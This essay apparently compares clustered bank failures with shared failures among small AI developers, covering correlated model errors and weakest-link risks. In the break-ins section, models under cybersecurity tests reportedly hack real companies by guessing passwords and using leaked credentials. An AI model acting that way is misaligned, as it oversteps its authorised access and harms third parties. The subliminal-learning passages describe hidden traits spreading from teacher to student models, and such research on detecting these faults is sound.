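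A government was less likely to intervene in a bank of given financial health if the country's other banks were short of capital. As the other banks' health rose from the 25th percentile to the 75th, the rate of takeover or closure rose by 15% to 40%. A bad economy alone should produce the opposite pattern, with more banks failing when their competitors are weak too. The result held after Brown and Dinç allowed for growth, inflation, banking crises and the size of the bank. They found no sign that governments delayed because other banks had lent to the failing one, but their yearly data could easily miss overnight loans.

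The delay was greater in countries with larger budget deficits. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, a government that finds it expensive to raise money is less likely to rescue banks and more likely to sell them. In practice, a government can also do nothing, which costs little at first. That may be why governments short of money waited longer.

This is good evidence of leniency toward weak banks in a weak system, but it doesn't show that small banks get the same treatment, because the sample contains only the largest banks in each country. The effect was stronger for the larger banks in the sample. Brown and Dinç also lacked reliable data on milder help, such as emergency loans. They leave open whether banks had taken similar risks because they expected leniency.

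There is little evidence on that question. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study of American banks from 1976 to 2001, which found that their share prices moved more alike when the industry was short of capital. That could mean that weak banks were herding, taking similar risks in the hope of being rescued together, or that the same bad news had hit them all. Acharya and Yorulmazer acknowledge that no direct evidence links rescues to herding.

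### The savings and loan crisis

In the 1980s, thousands of small American lenders got into trouble for the same reason. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money as fixed-rate mortgages lasting decades. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more while their income from old mortgages stayed the same. The mortgages also lost value. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, gives the example of a $100,000 mortgage at 8% that might have been worth only $80,000 at the new rates. A thrift with $5 of capital for every $100 of such loans would have lost four times its capital.

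The thrifts' past record gave little warning, as only 143 had failed in the previous 45 years, about three a year. At the end of 1982, 415 of the remaining 3,287, or one in eight, were insolvent. The insolvent thrifts had $220 billion in assets, an average of about $530 million each, far below the thresholds Congress set for large banks after 2008.

Closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but their insurance fund had only $6.3 billion. This shortfall is the clearest sign that so many thrifts failing at once was worse than the same number failing separately, because the fund could have paid for a few closures each year. Regulators instead kept them open, loosened the accounting rules, and cut the minimum capital requirement from 5% of insured deposits to 3%. Congress and several states also let thrifts make riskier loans.

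Some officials thought the losses existed only on paper and would disappear once interest rates fell. They were partly right, since many thrifts returned to profit in 1983. But the owners of insolvent thrifts had nothing left to lose, like the judgment-proof firms in Shavell's theory. Robinson's *Savings and Loan Crisis* describes how these "zombie" thrifts offered savers high interest rates and put the money into ever riskier projects. If a project succeeded, the owners might recover, and if it failed, the insurance fund or taxpayers would pay.

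The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion, more than six times the 1983 estimate. Delay explains only part of the increase, because nearly 500 new thrifts also opened between 1980 and 1986, and property markets later fell. The FDIC also kept weak savings banks open in the same years, but with more success, which a national commission attributed partly to limits on the banks' growth.

The thrifts were alike because of their origins and the rules they faced, not because they hoped to be rescued. People who wanted to buy homes founded the first ones in the 1800s to pool their savings, and the rules long limited the industry to mortgages. The expectation of leniency therefore doesn't explain the original losses well, though it probably made the later ones worse.

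### Other reasons to be alike

Bankers may also copy each other to protect their reputations. A manager's losses look more like bad luck than incompetence if other banks made similar loans and lost money too. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a model by Rajan in which managers admit to bad loans when the whole sector is in trouble, because investors are then more forgiving.

A bank can also suffer when a similar bank fails, because investors take the failure as bad news about the survivor and charge it more to borrow. In an earlier model by Acharya and Yorulmazer, this gives banks a reason to make similar investments, so that they are more likely to survive together. Similar investments also make them more likely to fail together, but owners care less about that because they can't lose more than they have invested.

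Banks become more alike through ordinary business, too. They split large loans among themselves in syndicates and sell bundles of their loans to other banks. Each bank then depends less on its own borrowers, but as Chari points out, all of them end up with much the same portfolio. Each bank can therefore look safer by itself while the banks become more likely to fail together.

Ending bailouts would do nothing about these other causes. To prevent joint failures, a regulator would have to look at what the banks have in common, whatever the reason for it.

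### Rules for a group of small banks

If the main problem is a shared cause, the simplest remedy is to limit every bank's exposure to it, whatever the bank's size. In 1980, a rule against any thrift taking on so much risk that a three-percentage-point rise in interest rates would cost it more than half its capital would have addressed the danger. A size threshold would not have worked, because the danger was spread across thousands of thrifts.

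Other remedies reduce the extra harm from joint failures. A larger insurance fund would have let regulators close insolvent thrifts sooner. Acharya and Yorulmazer find, in a version of their model with many banks, that the government does best to lend to the surviving banks so that they can buy the failed ones. This avoids a sale to outsiders and preserves the reward for surviving when others fail, but it can't work if every bank has failed.

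A government that can't credibly refuse all rescues may still be able to choose which banks it rescues. Wagner and Zeng (2024), in *Too-many-to-fail and the design of bailout regimes*, find that herding disappears in their model if the government names in advance a group of banks to rescue first. Philippon and Wang, in *Let the Worst One Fail*, propose that the government support the banks that performed best and close or merge the worst. A troubled bank would then gain less from other banks being in equal trouble, because it would compete with them for help.

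Both schemes require the government to choose between banks during a crisis, and American law makes that harder. Dávila and Walther note that the Dodd–Frank Act restricts emergency lending to programs open to a broad range of institutions. Congress wanted to prevent favors to individual banks, but a program open to nearly every institution also rewards banks for failing together.

Chari proposes that regulators test how the whole banking system would cope with a shock, and judge each bank by whether it adds to the system's exposure or reduces it. If 100 small banks each have $1 billion in assets, with 40% in office buildings, together they have $40 billion at risk, as much as a single $100 billion bank with the same mix. A supervisor could detect this shared exposure without requiring long reports, by asking each bank for its largest types of loan and its likely loss if interest rates rose.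 If small banks didn't have to report even that much, the supervisor might not discover what they had in common until they began to fail.

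## Whether many small AI developers could fail together

Small AI developers that all build on the same model resemble small banks that all lend to the same industry, because one fault could hit them all. But they would have the banks' problem only if their joint failure did more harm than the same number of separate failures, and if hope of a rescue gave them a reason to be alike. There is good evidence that AI models share faults, little evidence about how much harm joint failures would do, and apparently none that developers expect a rescue.

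### Models that make the same mistakes

The simplest shared cause of failure is a common base model. If 500 companies fine-tune the same open-weight model, all 500 products will have any flaw that fine-tuning doesn't remove. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that adding more agents doesn't diversify this risk, because a fault in the shared model reaches all of them at once. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so they don't show how large the risk is.

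Models from different companies also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and from a second set of 71 models to 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set, compared with 13% by chance. In the second set they did so 60% of the time, while random guesses among the three wrong options would match a third of the time.

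Models from the same company or with the same architecture were more likely to give the same wrong answer. More accurate models were too, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually coincide on 91%, the extra 9 points are half of the 18 that were possible, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers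 as a disagreement and allows for how confident each model was. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes.

Faulty answer keys could explain some of the errors that models share. If the key is wrong, two good models will agree on the true answer and both be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this with small models that made rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged possible key errors in 5.5% of the questions, but removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

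In that study, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. When N estimates have errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as good as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Thirty estimates with a correlation of 0.59 are therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and 200 would be worth only 1.69. Commercial models don't look any more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. For human forecasters, the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3.

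Correlations between pairs can also understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) analysed the answers of 67 models from 21 providers to 330 maths problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. Seventeen problems are a small sample, and a few might have faulty answer keys. But a supervisor who looked only at pairs of models would probably have underestimated the risk of all of them failing together.

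Taking the majority answer from several models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%).

These are all wrong answers to test questions, so they harmed nobody. They show that 50 models from 50 developers are less independent than they seem, but not that the same attack would work on all of them. They are more relevant to safety testing, because developers often use one model to grade another's answers. Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. If most small developers used the same judge,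 it could miss the same flaw in all their models.

### Faults that pass from teacher to student

A small developer can train a model cheaply on another model's output, but this may copy faults that nobody can see in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in *Nature* and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out everything but the numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the lists. For many of the animals, the student was then more likely to name that animal as its favourite than a student whose teacher had no such instruction.

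The effect was sometimes very large. In a test on Alibaba's Qwen that used politicians instead of animals, about 78% of one student model's answers named Donald Trump, compared with 0.06% of the control's. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a European model. For a few animals, it was reversed.

The number of developers that could inherit a fault this way depends on how similar the teacher and student must be. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between Qwen and another model, OLMo. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer in much smaller models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the animal than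 any control did, and the typical student's preference rose by 35 percentage points. When one was Pythia and the other OLMo, only 14% of students beat every control, typically by 2.5 points.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on how developers fine-tune. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tied it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and mostly disappeared when the model had different standing instructions in use than in training. Tang and colleagues did find the effect with full fine-tuning, but only in a tiny model.

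Even if Nief and colleagues are right, small developers have the most reason to use LoRA, because it is cheap. The concern is that a popular fine-tuned version of an open model could pass on a fault when other developers use its output to train their own copies of the same model. Most of the evidence so far is about models' favourite animals, and it is unclear how reliably a dangerous fault would spread in ordinary use.

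### Seven break-ins from one contractor's tests

The clearest case of AI developers failing from the same cause involves large developers. Anthropic's three break-ins in 2026 resulted from a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the tests. Two of Anthropic's competitors had the same problem.

Meta said on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. According to Meta's explanation, reported by Gold (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access, and the model then exploited a vulnerability in the other company's systems. The Information, which first reported the incident, said the model also changed those systems. Irregular called the incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

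In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during Irregular's tests. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* describes how. In one test, Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and it guessed a password to get into the real company's service. In the other two, it found other companies' credentials in public files while searching the web, and used them. Google said Gemini stopped each time. Google hadn't announced the break-ins earlier because it thought its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

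That makes seven victims of one contractor's mistake. The Business Times also lists OpenAI among the developers with breaches in Irregular's tests. But The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports a different cause for OpenAI's case: its agent reached the internet by exploiting an unknown flaw. OpenAI may have had a separate incident with Irregular, or The Business Times may be wrong to list it.

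Anthropic, Meta and Google compete and train their models separately, yet they had the same kind of accident because they bought the same service. Small developers would probably depend even more on such contractors. Sharing evaluators saves them money, but it also means that one evaluator's mistake could cause many of them to fail together.

One advantage of the shared cause was that a single repair could protect all the affected developers. Irregular told them in late July and says it has fixed the problem. If each developer had made its own mistake, each would have had to find it.

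### When joint failures do more harm

In many cases, the total harm from several failures is just the sum of the harm from each. If 100 small chatbots give the same bad medical advice and each harms ten users, they harm 1,000 people, whether in the same week or over ten years. The break-ins in Irregular's tests seem to have been like this, since they happened over at least two months and no report describes one making another worse.

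Joint failures do extra harm when the victims need the same limited help. Suppose a hacked company loses $1 million a week until a specialist team has cleaned its systems. Each cleanup takes a week, and there are ten teams. If 100 break-ins happen one at a time, each company loses $1 million, for a total of $100 million. If the same 100 break-ins happen at once, the teams can clean only ten companies a week, so the last ten lose $10 million each and the total loss is $550 million.

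The same reasoning applies to banks' fraud checks. When one voice-cloning tool becomes able to fool a bank's automatic check, the bank may have enough staff to phone every customer whose payment looks suspicious. But if 50 tools built on one model become able to do so in the same week, some payments will go through before staff can phone the customers.

When one AI coding service stops, its users can switch to another, but they lose that option if all the services run on the same failed cloud host. Agents that trade in the same market can also make each other's errors worse. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies agents whose similar decisions change the market they all respond to. Two chatbots that give bad advice to different people don't affect each other in this way.

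Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people in unrelated ways, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20% got none. Being rejected by all 20 firms probably hurts one person more than a single rejection hurts each of 20 people, so the similarity of the models adds harm even though the total number of rejections is the same.

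Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute that this makes similar algorithms worse. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one however similar the algorithms are, because a firm whose first choice has taken another job hires the next person on its list. This is a good reply about employment, but it doesn't apply to security, where the number of successful attacks isn't fixed. They also argue that a fault in one shared algorithm can be easier to detect and remove than faults scattered across many, which does apply to security.

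Joint failures can take less work to fix than separate ones. If an expert needs a month to find and fix a flaw, 100 developers with different flaws need 100 months of expert time. If they all have the same flaw, they need one month plus the time to install the fix. The saving in time is smaller with open-weight models, since some people will keep using the old version.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) uses "systemic risk" to mean a breakdown of some social or institutional function, and treats collective harm greater than the sum of individual harms as one mark of it. Nobody seems to have recorded an AI failure that clearly fits this description. Joint failures might do extra harm because response teams are limited and alternatives would be missing, which is plausible but hard to quantify.

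### Whether anything works like a rescue

A government rescues banks because closing many at once is expensive. It has much less reason to rescue small AI developers, which hold no insured deposits. The nearest equivalent to a rescue would be lenient enforcement. An authority that would order one company to withdraw a faulty product might hesitate if 500 companies sold products with the same fault, because too many customers would lose a service or because it lacked the staff to pursue them all.

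Such leniency could give developers a reason to be alike. Suppose a developer must choose between a popular base model and an unusual one, each with a 5% chance a year of a fault that carries a $2 million fine. If the authority forgives faults that everyone shares, the unusual model costs the developer $100,000 a year in expected fines and the popular one costs nothing. In the banking model, a bank has some reason to be different, because it can profit by buying a failed rival. A developer would not have that reason, because a lenient authority lets its rivals stay in business.

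There seems to be no published evidence that any developer has chosen a model, a tool or a contractor because it expected leniency. Such evidence would be hard to find, because developers have better reasons to make the same choices. A popular base model, for example, is usually cheap, capable and well documented. The savings and loan associations also resembled one another for ordinary reasons.

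The reaction to the 2026 break-ins doesn't settle the question. Meta and Irregular both stressed that Meta's incident resembled ones that other companies had already disclosed, which suggests they saw some value in its not being the only one. But this was public relations, and no regulator is known to have accepted it as an excuse. A group of Republican state attorneys general had meanwhile asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face break-in.

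American negligence law also limits how much a firm can gain by doing what its competitors do. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for lost cargo because the boats had no working radios, although few other tug companies supplied them. An AI developer that used the same careless test setup as its competitors could also be held liable.

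### When one failure is enough

Small developers can be dangerous together even if they never fail at the same time, because some harms, called weakest-link harms, occur if any one of many actors fails. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island on which each landowner builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The lowest wall determines whether the island floods. Similarly, if one developer's model gives someone working instructions for a pandemic virus, it doesn't help that 199 other models refused.

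Suppose 200 developers each have a 0.5% chance a year of a catastrophic lapse, and their lapses are independent. The chance that none has a lapse in a given year is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. The table compares this case with one in which the lapses have shared causes.

| How alike the 200 developers are | Chance of at least one lapse in a year | How many lapse together |
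|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | Usually one or two |
| Ten groups of 20, identical within each group | 4.9% | Usually 20 |
| All identical | 0.5% | 200 |

As in the example of 100 small banks, every row averages one lapse a year, so the expected harm is the same if the harm from each lapse adds up. If one lapse does all the damage and further ones add nothing, similarity makes the developers much safer. If that damage is $1 billion, the independent developers would cause $633 million of expected harm a year and the identical ones $5 million. For the identical developers to be as dangerous, 200 simultaneous lapses would have to do about $127 billion of damage.

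Similarity therefore increases the risk of overloaded response teams but lowers the risk that at least one developer makes a fatal mistake. A regulator who encouraged developers to use ten base models instead of one would make a failure of all 200 far less likely, but would raise the chance of at least one failure from 0.5% to 4.9%.

A rule that makes every developer more careful helps with both, but it has to be very effective where one lapse is enough. Halving each developer's risk to 0.25% still leaves a 39% chance of at least one lapse, down from 63%. For the 200 together to be as safe as a single developer with a 0.5% risk, each would need a risk of about one in 40,000. By this argument, small developers with catastrophic capabilities need a stricter standard than a large one does, but size thresholds give them a looser one.

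The argument applies only to developers whose models could cause a catastrophe, and there may be few such developers today. The 0.5% figure is also invented. On the other hand, the calculation treats lapses as random, while someone who wants help with a weapon can try one model after another until one complies, so the most careless developer matters far more than the average one.

This can happen even if no developer is careless. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, which they called the unilateralist's curse. Several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone, and the one who most overestimates its benefits takes it. Suppose 20 developers are each deciding whether to publish the weights of a similar model. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. If their judgments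 are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one publishes.

One remedy is for each developer to publish only if most of the others agree. If the 20 developers judge the danger independently, the chance that a majority is wrong is less than one in a million. If they all rely on similar models or the same evaluator, the chance that they are all wrong together could be as high as 10%. That is still much lower than the 88% risk when each developer decides alone, so developers should defer to the group even if its members' judgments are not independent.

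### Whether the real problem is concentration

Most of the shared causes lie with the small developers' suppliers. One company trained the base model, another rents out the chips, and a third runs the tests. On this view, the danger comes from a few suppliers that everyone depends on, and regulators can deal with it by supervising those suppliers and leaving small developers alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports part of this view. It says that a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, underpin products in healthcare, finance and education, so a single flaw can harm several sectors at once.

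This reply is mostly right about joint failures, because a flaw in a base model is easier to prevent in one place than in 500.

But the reply supports rules based on dependence more than rules based on size. Irregular surely earns far less than Google or Meta, and one mistake there affected both. A revenue threshold might not cover a company like Irregular, and a compute threshold wouldn't, because the company tests models instead of training them. It would be better to measure how many developers rely on a supplier and how quickly they could replace it. The Federal Reserve's basic score for the largest banks already includes how hard each one would be to replace.

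Some shared faults have no obvious common supplier. Kim and colleagues found similar errors in models from different companies. In a smaller group of 15 models, Chen kept only one per provider and still found more joint failures than the correlations predicted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that separately developed models may process information in similar ways and so share vulnerabilities. This may be because they learn from much the same text, or because accurate models become alike whatever they learn from. A regulator that supervised every supplier could still miss these faults unless it tested models from many developers on the same tasks and looked for shared failures.

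Small developers also have to do some of the work. When the supplier of a base model publishes a corrected version, each company that built on the old one has to find out, adapt the new one and replace its product. A company that doesn't know which version it started from can't do this. Keeping a record of the base model and installing important fixes would take little work compared with running dangerous-capability tests, and even a very small developer could do both.

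Supervising suppliers helps least with weakest-link harm. If a developer fine-tuning a model removes its safeguards, either by accident or because it decides it doesn't need them, the model's supplier may have done nothing wrong. Once a model with hazardous knowledge is public, the chance of at least one lapse rises with the number of developers who have the model, even if they all got it from the same supplier.
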